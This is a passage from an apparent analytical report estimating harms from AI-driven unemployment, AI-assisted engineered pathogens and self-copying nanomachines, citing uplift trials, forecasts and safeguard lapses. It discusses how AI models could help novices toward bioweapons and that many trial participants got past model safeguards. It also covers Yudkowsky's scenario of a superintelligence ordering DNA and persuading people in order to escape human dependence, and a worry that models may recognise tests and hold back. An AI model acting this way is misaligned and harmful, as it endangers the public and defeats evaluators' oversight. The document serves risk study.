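These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Doubling capital per worker triples the rate at which people become short of work. When the share of people short of work doubles, average pay falls by about 20%. Higher productivity can cut prices by at most 20%, and in the main version this applies to only half of what people buy, so AI can lower the cost of living by no more than 10%. The model leaves out the growing profits of the people who own the AI and any government intervention.

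The model therefore illustrates how a slump could reinforce itself if nobody replaced the lost income. It can't show how well replacing that income would work. The paper is partly about wellbeing, but the model doesn't measure it and uses income and spending as rough substitutes.

### Full pay for life without work

Suppose an insurance clerk loses her job to an AI agent at 40, and the state pays her old salary of $60,000, adjusted for inflation, until she dies. Her income is as high as before and steadier. She may still miss the routine and status of work, and she has lost her bargaining power.

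An experiment in Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh separated the effects of work from those of pay more cleanly than any study of layoffs. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues gave some of 745 people a paid job and others the same amount of money without work. The job improved psychological wellbeing substantially more than the money did, and 66% of those with jobs were willing to keep working for a while without pay. People in a refugee camp have few other ways to fill a day, so the clerk, who could join a choir or look after her grandchildren, would probably miss work less than they would.

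Status may be easier to restore. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in *Changing Identity* (2014) that unemployed Germans became much more satisfied with their lives when they retired, though they still had no work. Being a pensioner is more respectable than being unemployed. If millions of people received full pay for life, and everyone thought of it as a pension, much of the shame might disappear.

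A government payment would not restore the clerk's bargaining power, because she could vote but could no longer threaten to strike or to leave for a rival employer. If a new government cut her payment to $20,000 when she was 55, she would struggle to return to work, because her skills would be 15 years out of date and AI would be doing her old job. Shares in AI companies that she owned outright would protect her better than a benefit that parliament could change each year.

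### How many extra deaths a ten-point rise might bring

One way to estimate the deaths from a ten-point rise in US unemployment is to multiply the 17 million people it would put out of work by the extra risk of death that unemployed people face. If about 3 in 1,000 of them would die in an ordinary year, 51,000 would die even without any effect of unemployment. *Interventions to suppress the coronavirus pandemic will increase unemployment* draws on a review of 42 studies in which death rates were 25% to 77% higher among unemployed people than among those in work. *Unemployment and cause-specific mortality among the Belgian working-age population* gives annual death rates of 566 per 100,000 for unemployed men and 243 for men in work. For women, the rates were 195 and 122.

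The other way is to scale up the effects on whole areas. About three million Americans die each year, and 17 million people make up about 6% of US adults.

| Basis | Change in US deaths per year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review of 42 studies | 13,000 to 39,000 more | Sick people are more likely to be unemployed |
| Pennsylvania layoffs, first years | 26,000 to 51,000 more | Long-serving men, mostly in heavy industry |
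| Belgian death rates, half men and half women | 34,000 more | No correction for poor health before job loss |
| Areas that lost jobs to imports | 280,000 more | Mostly factory jobs |
| Areas hit by the 2007 to 2009 recession | 150,000 fewer | The benefit may depend on a shrinking economy |

The area-based estimates are the least reliable here. They extrapolate from the effects of much smaller job losses to a ten-point rise in unemployment, and because they compare one place with another, they miss anything that affects the whole country at once. Finkelstein and colleagues also cite research on almost three dozen countries over 200 years in which small recessions were associated with fewer deaths and large ones with more.

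If AI caused mass unemployment while output rose and nothing replaced the lost income, a reasonable range is 10,000 to 50,000 extra deaths a year. This could be too high, because AI may mostly displace the young, and only about 1 in 1,000 people in their twenties dies each year. It could also be too low, because it leaves out deaths that come long after people return to work. If each of the 17 million lost 1 to 1.5 years of life, as the Pennsylvania men did, the total would be 17 to 26 million years. That is as many years as would be lost if roughly 425,000 to 640,000 people died with 40 years left to live. If unemployment moved from one group of people to another, more than 17 million would suffer the lasting effect.

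At 10,000 to 50,000 deaths a year, 100,000 to 500,000 people would die over ten years, fewer than the million deaths that count as catastrophic in the survey by Saeri and colleagues. Unhappiness among the living may be a greater loss than the deaths. If unemployment lowers life satisfaction by one point, 17 million people lose 17 million WELLBYs a year. With a neutral point of 0, that equals the loss from about 61,000 deaths of people who had a life satisfaction of 7 and 40 years left to live. If full pay halved the fall in satisfaction, the remaining loss would equal that from about 30,000 deaths a year.

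## Engineered pathogens: what AI adds and how many could die

Most of the people harmed by mass unemployment would survive it, whereas an engineered pathogen could kill millions within months. But nobody has ever deliberately started a pandemic, so researchers have to estimate the risk step by step, and they have tested only some of the steps.

### Five steps to a deliberate epidemic

For someone to cause a deadly epidemic with AI's help, five things must be true:

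- The person wants to kill a great many people.
- AI supplies knowledge that the person lacks.
- The person can carry out the laboratory work.
- The pathogen spreads from one victim to the next.
- Defences fail to stop it.

According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, biological attacks are rare mainly because people who want to kill seldom have the necessary skill. Anthropic's Dario Amodei fears that AI could give that skill to malicious but otherwise average people.

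Suppose someone wants to cause mass death, and AI has a 20% chance of supplying the knowledge they lack. Suppose also that they have a 10% chance of getting the laboratory work right, the pathogen has a 20% chance of spreading, and defences have a 25% chance of failing. Multiplying these gives an overall chance of 0.1%. If a better model doubled the chances for both knowledge and laboratory work, the overall chance would rise fourfold, to 0.4%.

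One attempt in a thousand sounds reassuring, but the number of attempts matters too. If each has a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 0.1%, ten attempts give a 1% chance of an epidemic, 100 give 9.5% and 1,000 give 63%. The formula assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, but they might not. A chatbot that gave everyone the same bad advice would make all their attempts fail, and governments would probably clamp down after the first serious attack.

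Also, a single very capable AI system would strengthen several steps at once. If it raised each of the four chances in the example to 80%, one attempt would succeed 41% of the time. A system pursuing its own goals would not need a person who wanted mass death, though it would need someone or something to do the physical work. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory, cutting the cost of making a protein by 40%. That research was ordinary and useful, but if such laboratories become common, preventing misuse will depend more on owners checking who uses them and less on users lacking manual skill.

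### Novices in a laboratory

The best public evidence on laboratory work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to also use leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025 to work through five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone, and nobody taught them how to do the tasks.

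The main test was whether people finished the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). So few people finished that the trial could not rule out either that AI seriously hindered them or that it more than doubled their success rate.

There were some signs that AI helped. In the task of growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the stage. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI most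 likely gave a modest benefit, but the pooled analysis deserves less trust because the researchers chose it after seeing the main result.

The participants were also lukewarm about the chatbots. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with chatbots became less convinced that the chatbots were helping, while people without them became more convinced that chatbots would have helped.

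### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks that are relevant to security and need only a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, each typically did one longer task, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

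AI raised novices' accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5% to more than 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that number is a ratio of odds. At 5% accuracy, the odds of a right answer are 1 to 19, and multiplying them by 4.16 gives odds of about 1 to 4.6, or 18% accuracy.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks people to work out what has gone wrong in an experiment, novices with AI scored 27.7%, novices without it 5.1%, and expert virologists 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The AI models often scored higher alone than with a novice's help, so the novices were not making full use of them. AI made no clear difference on a long virology task in which everyone received the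 key scientific paper. This may mean that AI helped on the other tests mainly by finding the right information, though Zhang and colleagues also report some mistakes in how they ran that task.

### Why the studies give different impressions

| | Laboratory trial | Computer study |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 153 | 57 |
| Comparison group | Internet only | Internet only |
| Measure of success | Finishing three core tasks | Right answers |
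| With AI | 5.2% | More than 17% |
| Without AI | 6.6% | About 5% |
| Effect of AI (95% interval) | Success rate 0.79 times as high (0.24 to 2.62) | Odds 4.16 times as high (2.63 to 6.87) |

Both studies used models of about the same generation, so better AI can't explain the difference. Part of it comes from how they measured success. The test gave novices credit for each right answer, but in the trial, failing any step in a long sequence meant failing overall. So few people finished that the trial would probably have missed a moderate benefit.

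Laboratory work also requires tacit knowledge, the know-how gained through practice. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, argues in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that turning genetic material into a live virus is much harder than it sounds. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that helped to create the Virology Capabilities Test, doubts that the need for such knowledge offers much protection. Its scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

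The chatbots' own mistakes were another cause. Joe Torres, who helped run the laboratory trial, told the Hindustan Times that they would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. They looked at a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as succeeding at this step, but only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that the problem was a lack of manual skill. The notebooks showed that only 29 people had used a plan that could have worked, so the success rate for the manual work was 41% rather than 21%.

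The people who spotted the right plan may also have been the most able, so the others might not have done as well even with better advice. Still, wrong advice is a barrier that AI companies are steadily removing. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Only another laboratory trial would show how many more novices would now succeed.

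### What newer models may have changed

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, found more worrying laboratory results than Hong and colleagues did. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on tests of more than 30 advanced systems. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone. AISI checked the plans in a laboratory. Its internal studies also found that novices could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with AI's help.

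RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* goes further, concluding that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. It bases this on examples of guidance from models, which are good evidence that models supply knowledge but weaker evidence that a novice could use it. An earlier review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), found the research on AI and biological risk immature and often speculative. The randomised studies since then have answered part of that criticism.

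The latest models score between 55% and 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about as well as teams of top virologists, according to the Hindustan Times. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compared AI agents with PhD biologists. The agents matched or beat the biologists on well-documented technical work but had mixed results on tasks that required creativity.

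AI companies reach similar conclusions in their system cards, which report their tests of new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, distinguishes two levels of danger. At the lower level, a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic isn't sure that Mythos 5.1 has reached this level but treats it as though it has. At the higher level, a model could replace one of the few leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 has not reached this level.

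In a test, experts tried to use the model for harm and gave it a median rating of 2 out of 4 for biology, meaning it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. It rarely produced new ideas, and some of the quantities it gave turned out to be guesses. People who knew enough to challenge its advice tended to catch the errors, while others carried them into later work. An unskilled attacker would therefore get less help from the model than its test scores suggest.

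The models that followed in November seem to be modest improvements. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that no team's plan in one biology exercise scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. His *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI rated its newest models "High" for biological and chemical capabilities, one level below "Critical". He worries that such models may recognise a test and hold back. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside critique of the Mythos 5.1 card, urges Anthropic to run more tests with human participants and commission independent risk assessments.

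### What experts think AI adds

The largest survey on this question is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median forecast was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, or to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus.

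Most participants expected AI to match the virologists on the test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers now imply a yearly risk of about 1.5%. But experts who thought this ability was five years away may have assumed that AI would by then be far more powerful in other respects too. If they learned that a 2025 chatbot had passed, they might decide that the test indicates danger less reliably than they had thought.

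Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates each step separately for attacks by an individual or very small group that engineers a virus. Without better AI, about 89,000 people worldwide could do this and avoid being stopped beforehand. Righetti's figures imply that only about one in 12 million of them would try in a given year. An attack would have a 20% chance of growing into an epidemic, which would kill 2.5 million people on average. This gives a 0.15% chance of such an epidemic each year.

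Righetti then supposes that AI can coach people through laboratory work and attack planning, and that an extra 10% of science and technology graduates could make a virus as complex as influenza. The number of capable people would rise elevenfold, to 981,000. The newcomers would be less inclined to try than trained biologists, so the annual risk of an epidemic would rise only sevenfold, to about 1%.

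| Forecaster | Event | Yearly chance without the AI advance | Yearly chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's median expert | People cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Righetti | An attack by an individual or tiny group causes an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Righetti's 11 reviewers, median | The same | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |

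The 10-point rise from AI in Righetti's scenario is well above the effect found in the laboratory trial, where novices with AI did slightly worse than those without it. The top of the trial's 95% interval was a gain of about 11 percentage points in the completion rate, so a 10-point rise is near the upper end of what the results support for mid-2025 models.

Righetti estimates that the AI advance would raise expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. However, multiplying a 1.05% chance by an average of 2.5 million deaths gives about 26,000. The 14,000 figure appears to be the median of many simulations, while a few enormous epidemics raise the average. Expected loss depends on the average, so AI adds closer to 22,000 deaths a year than 12,000. Applying the same average of 2.5 million deaths to the Forecasting Research Institute's figures gives 30,000 additional deaths a year.

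These estimates are far below the Delphi study's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks over five years, though that figure also counted financial losses. A risk of 1.5% a year comes to about 7% over five years. The estimates are also much less certain than they look, because nobody has good data on how many people would attempt an attack. If the assumed number is ten times too high, the estimated risk is also ten times too high.

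### How many people past outbreaks killed

Natural pandemics have killed far more people than any biological attack. The tolls below are rough, since many deaths went unrecorded.

| Event | Deaths | Share of the world's population |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza, 1918 to 1920 | About 50 million (estimates run from 17 to 100 million) | About 2.7% |
| Covid-19 | 15 to 30 million, including unreported deaths | 0.2% to 0.4% |
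| Influenza, 1977, probably from a laboratory or vaccine trial | About 700,000 | 0.02% |
| Leak from a Soviet military laboratory, 1979 | At least 66 | Negligible |
| Letters containing a biological agent, United States, 2001 | 5 | Negligible |

If a pandemic killed the same share of the world's population today as the 1918 flu did, about 220 million people would die. That flu killed about 0.65% of Americans, so Martin and Pindyck's example, in which 5% die, is better read as a pandemic much worse than the one the United States had in 1918.

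Small groups have mostly failed to kill people with biological weapons. In 1984 a religious movement in Oregon contaminated salad bars and made 751 people ill, but nobody died. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its biological attacks in the early 1990s are not known to have killed anyone, and it then turned to nerve gas. States have killed far more people. Estimates of the deaths from Japan's biological warfare in China in the 1930s and 1940s range from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand.

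The 1977 flu may be the most important case for estimating the risk. The strain had disappeared in the 1950s and came back almost unchanged, as if it had been kept in a freezer. If people released it by accident, they have caused at least one epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in the past 50 years. That suggests a rate of about 2% a year, well above the median expert's estimate of 0.3%. One event is too few to establish a firm rate, and laboratories are more careful now. But more laboratories work with dangerous microbes, and scientists still disagree about whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory.

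### Why an engineered pathogen could be worse, and extinction much harder

Evolution favours viruses that spread, whether or not they kill. Someone who wanted to kill many people could choose or alter a pathogen for its deadliness and release it in several places before anyone noticed. The victims might also have no immunity. Smallpox killed an estimated five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520 after Europeans brought it to Mexico, according to Transformer's article on AI biorisk.

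The designer would also face difficulties that evolution does not. A change that makes a virus deadlier may make it spread less well, and testing the result would mean infecting people without being caught. Designing a pathogen worse than any known one takes more originality than copying one, and Anthropic found that its model rarely has new ideas. Righetti estimates that if AI also helped to discover new viruses capable of causing epidemics, expected deaths would rise from 14,000 to 50,000 a year.

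Killing everyone is much harder than killing millions. A pathogen that killed 99% of people would leave 80 million alive, and one that killed 99.99% would leave 800,000. To kill everyone, a pathogen would have to reach remote islands, Antarctic research stations and submarines, and kill even people with genetic resistance. As deaths mounted, survivors would avoid one another, leaving fewer people exposed to infection. Survivors might then starve or fight, but with 80 million people scattered across the world, it is hard to see how every group would die out. One possible exception is mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary life, which human immune systems might not recognise.

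*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that both experts and superforecasters in the 2022 forecasting tournament thought biological threats were less likely than AI or nuclear war to cause a catastrophe or human extinction. But the two groups disagreed about how likely an engineered pathogen that killed a tenth of humanity would be to kill everyone. The experts' medians imply a chance of about one in three, while the superforecasters' imply about one in 80. The superforecasters' estimate fits the physical obstacles to killing everyone better, though neither group had any examples to learn from.

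### Defences

ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis that proposes nine layers of defence. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but may be useless against a government, which has its own scientists and suppliers, so other countries mostly have to rely on deterrence.

Gene-synthesis screening makes the materials for a pathogen harder to get. Companies that make DNA to order check whether the requested sequence is dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. Screening works even if the customer has learned from AI how to make a pathogen, but all suppliers have to take part. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could design orders that would pass such checks and still produce a working virus. The model met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, and Anthropic doubts that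 the test predicts much about real-world success.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the yearly risk at 1.25% in the scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. They estimated it would fall to 0.4% if the major economies made screening compulsory and AI companies kept their models closed and hard to trick. Together, these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added.

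That assumption about closed models does not hold in 2026, when anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's filters. AISI found that recent open models performed about as well in cybersecurity tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If biology is similar, a closed model's safeguards delay access to its abilities by less than a year. Instead of relying on filters, developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data. AISI found in October 2026 that this worked for models of proteins, but that the protection might not survive further training.

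Closed models have stricter safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the public version, Claude Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research requests and passes them to a weaker model. Organisations can apply for fuller access. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes a similar system for specialised biological software, with stricter checks on users of riskier tools. But a filter broad enough to stop an attacker also slows down vaccine developers.

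Safeguards also fail. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with AI reported no difficulty getting past the models' protections in 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Companies do catch some misuse, but nobody outside them can tell what share of attempts they catch. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) includes biological misuse among the operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

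Vaccines and cleaner air work after a pathogen has escaped, whoever made it. In 2020, about 11 months passed between the publication of the Covid-19 virus's genome and the first approval of a fully tested vaccine. Several governments and health organisations want to cut this to 100 days. If an outbreak starts with 100 infections and doubles every week, about two million people will have been infected after 100 days. If it doubles every two weeks, the number is about 14,000. Slowing the spread therefore makes a fast vaccine far more useful.

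Ventilation, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light could slow an airborne disease even if nobody had identified it. If each infected person would normally infect 2.5 others, preventing 60% of infections would stop the outbreak from growing. Cleaner air in offices and schools would probably not achieve that alone, because people also infect one another at home. There is also little evidence from large trials on how much cleaner air reduces infections. It would do nothing against a disease that spreads only by touch or through food.

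Vaccines and cleaner air would be worth having even if AI added no risk. Samotsvety counts four pandemics that each killed more than a million people, which suggests a base rate of about 4% a year. That is more than three times the 1.2 percentage points that the median expert thought AI could add. Screening and model safeguards would not prevent a natural pandemic, so the case for them depends much more on how much AI helps an attacker.

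## Nanotechnology: whether self-copying machines are possible

Concern about molecular nanotechnology is based on physics and chemistry, and on the idea that an advanced AI system could design machines that human chemists have not been able to design. There is no historical evidence for it comparable to past pandemics, which show that a microbe can kill millions of people.

### Assemblers and nanofactories

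Most of what companies sell as nanotechnology is unrelated to self-copying machines. The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004) describes materials that are extremely small in one dimension, like some surface coatings, in two, like nanowires and nanotubes, or in all three, like nanoparticles. None of these can build anything. Like any new chemical, they might harm people or the environment, and the Royal Society called for immediate research into how nanoparticles affect both.

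Drexler proposed something very different in *Engines of Creation* (1986). The updated edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2023), contrasts "bulk technology", which handles atoms in huge numbers, with "molecular technology", which would handle them individually. When a chemist mixes two liquids, the molecules collide at random. In mechanosynthesis, the process Drexler proposed, a machine would hold one reactive molecule, carry it to a chosen spot and press it against another so that the two bonded only there.

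*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reproduces Drexler's description of an assembler, a box with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long. Conveyors bring molecules to the arm, and a tape (a long molecule with bumps along it) controls the arm's movements. With several arms and a simple computer, the whole device would need fewer than 150 million atoms. If the tape also held the instructions for building the device and copying the tape, one assembler could make another.

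Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) describes a factory that would fit on a desk. Its smallest devices would join molecules into parts, and larger devices would join those parts into bigger ones, up to handheld products. One of those products could be another factory. But the factory would stay in place and would need power, prepared chemicals and a computer program.

### Doubling, and what slows it down

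Fear of uncontrolled copying comes from simple arithmetic. If one machine of mass *m* takes a time *T* to make a copy, and every copy does the same, the total mass after a time *t* is

*M* = *m* × 2^(*t*/*T*)

Drexler assumed that a self-copying machine would have a billion atoms, a number chosen to leave a wide margin for error, and would add a million atoms a second. At that rate it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as fast as a bacterium. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be 68 billion machines, and within a day they would weigh more than a ton.

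*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) extended this calculation to all life on Earth. Carbon is about a thousand times scarcer in rock than in living things, so machines built mostly of carbon would use plants and animals as raw material. The smallest plausible machine would weigh about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, and the carbon in all living things would be enough for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of machines. One machine would reach that mass after 109 doublings, which would take 30 hours at Drexler's speed. After the first 100 doublings the machines would have used only 0.2% of the carbon, so people might notice nothing until the last two and a half hours.

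Freitas then worked out what would slow the machines down. Wind would take about 30 days to spread them across the whole world from a single site, though an attacker who released them at 10,000 sites could cut that to six hours. The machines might also run short of sulphur, because existing designs contain far more of it than living things or rocks do. Waiting for sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower, but a better design might avoid the problem.

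Heat is harder to avoid. Freitas assumes that building each kilogram of machine releases 100 megajoules, about twice the 48 megajoules that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives for a kilogram of new *E. coli* bacteria. Living things weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, so converting all of them into machines would release 5 × 10²³ joules. To keep the planet from warming by more than about 4°C, the machines could give off only about 10¹⁶ watts, or 6% of what the sun supplies. At that rate, the conversion would take 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months. If the machines finished in two weeks, the average surface temperature would reach the boiling point of water. Machines that wasted a thousandth as much energy could work a thousand times faster within the same limit, but nobody has a design for one.

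The heat limit slows total conversion but not destruction. McCluskey, in a reply to Freitas, points out that the machines could kill living things by cutting them into pieces, without converting all of them. If killing everything required converting only 1% of its mass, the 20 months would shrink to six days.

Freitas concludes that careful monitoring would catch every kind of attack early, but one of the paper's own scenarios casts doubt on this. In it, airborne machines would copy themselves using carbon from the air and power from sunlight until they blocked out the sun. This would take two days from the first machine, and existing instruments for measuring sunlight would detect the dimming only three and a half hours before the sun was blocked out. The two-day estimate leaves out the weeks the machines would need to spread from a single site, and better dust monitors could detect them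 sooner. The proposed defence, a fleet of other nanomachines with nets, would work only if the defenders already had the same technology.

### The premises behind an AI catastrophe

For AI to cause a catastrophe through self-copying machines, four things must be true:

- Such machines are physically possible.
- Advanced AI can design them with little experiment.
- A person or an AI system can build them.
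- The machines outcompete living things or get past human defences.

Chemists have known about Drexler's proposal for 40 years without building an assembler. The danger in the next few decades therefore depends heavily on how much better AI would be than human chemists at designing one.

### Drexler and Smalley

The best-known argument over whether assemblers are possible was between Drexler and Richard Smalley in 2003. Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes (hollow cages of carbon atoms). *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced their four letters.

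Smalley wrote in 2001 that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction. He argued that the fingers would be too fat to fit and that atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that nobody had proposed such fingers. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that make proteins in cells, carry out precise chemistry without them, because atoms in a molecule are already bonded to their neighbours.

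Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but argued that enzymes need water. He said that a machine that works in water cannot make steel, silicon crystals or most other materials of modern industry, and that nobody knew of an equivalent chemistry that worked without water. Drexler answered that the factories in *Nanosystems* contain no enzymes. They would hold molecules in position mechanically, which would prevent unwanted reactions, and could carry out a million steps a second with very few errors.

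In the last letter, Smalley compared this to making a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. Pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. Smalley had seen no convincing argument that more than a "very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

Smalley's point about the list was the best in the exchange, because only experiments can show how long the list is. But he went too far in treating Drexler's lack of a working plan as a sign that the idea could not work. His point about water matters less for safety than it did for industry, because the danger comes from self-copying. A machine limited to what Smalley called the "meat and bone of biology" could not make a laser, but it could copy itself, as bacteria do.

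Official reviews did not settle the matter. The British report of 2004 dismissed molecular manufacturing along with grey goo. In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies was more cautious, finding that researchers could calculate the speed, error rates and efficiency of such systems in theory but could not reliably predict what anyone would achieve in practice. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental results. The committee's judgement was fair, and it counts against confident claims on either side.

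### Would anyone need machines that run wild?

Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued in 2004 that molecular manufacturing does not require machines that live off the environment. A desktop factory that can make another factory is useful, and it stops when its owner cuts off the power or the chemicals. Making a machine that could also find and break down its own fuel and raw materials and survive outdoors would be much harder, and would have no commercial benefit for the owner. Freitas likewise thought it highly unlikely that machines able to consume the biosphere would arise purely by accident.

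This is a good argument against the laboratory accident scenario, but it does much less to rule out deliberate harm, and Phoenix and Drexler thought weapons were the more serious danger. If each factory could make another in a day, one factory could become a billion in 30 days, given enough materials. A government that built such factories first could arm itself faster than its rivals could respond, even with weapons that could not copy themselves. Its rivals might attack early because they knew this.

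An AI system with goals of its own might have reason to build self-copying machines even though companies have no commercial motive to, because the machines could operate without human suppliers.

It might also be hard to build self-copying machines that outcompete living things. Physics World's *the future of nanotechnology* explains that inside a cell, molecules move because other molecules constantly bombard them, whereas engineers tend to imagine pipes and tubes. Evolution has had billions of years to find designs that work under those conditions. But evolution can use only materials that living things can make, and it improves a design only in small steps that each have to work. Engineers don't have these limits, so the success of bacteria doesn't prove that nothing could outcompete them.

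### The route through proteins

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has given the best-known account of how AI could reach nanotechnology. In a 2008 essay, he describes a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human) that learns to predict how proteins fold. It designs proteins that will assemble themselves into a simple molecular machine, orders the DNA online and persuades someone to mix the ingredients. This first machine, which works in water like a cell, builds a more capable one, and after several generations of machines the AI no longer depends on people.

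In his debate with Smalley, Drexler had suggested a similar sequence, starting with machines that assemble themselves in water and using each generation to build the next with more control. He expected this to take a large, coordinated engineering programme, whereas Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could do most of the work by reasoning, with few experiments and little warning.

Critics reply that chemistry requires much trial and error. Physicists know the equations that govern molecules, but the computation needed to solve them exactly grows very rapidly with the number of electrons, so chemists rely on approximations. At room temperature, an error of about 6 kilojoules per mole in the energy needed to start a reaction changes its predicted speed tenfold, and simulations that are practical to run often make errors of that size. A 2006 simulation study took more than 100,000 hours of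 processor time to examine how one type of tool would place two carbon atoms on diamond.

Experiments also take time, however intelligent the experimenter is. If designing, making and testing a part takes a week, 100 consecutive rounds take nearly two years. An AI system could test thousands of parts at once, but that would not help when each round depends on the results of the one before.

Yudkowsky's side can answer that a good designer does not need to predict everything. Engineers build bridges without simulating every atom, because they choose designs that will hold even if the calculations are somewhat wrong. A superintelligence could look for molecular machines with similar safety margins and learn more than a human would from each experiment, so it could need far fewer experiments. But engineers know how large a bridge's margins should be because earlier bridges failed, and nobody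 has that experience with assemblers.

### Protein design in 2026

AI systems have been able to predict the shapes of most natural proteins fairly accurately since 2020, so the first step in Yudkowsky's story has largely come true. They can now also design new proteins. *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that OpenAI's general-purpose models can do this using only reasoning and computer code.

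In the main laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to attach to five targets, several of them connected with cancer or immune disease. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that 35 of the 322 candidates, about 11%, attached to their target. More than half of the 35 attached to the same target, and only one attached to the hardest. Specialised models helped by proposing the amino acid sequences and choosing which candidates to make.

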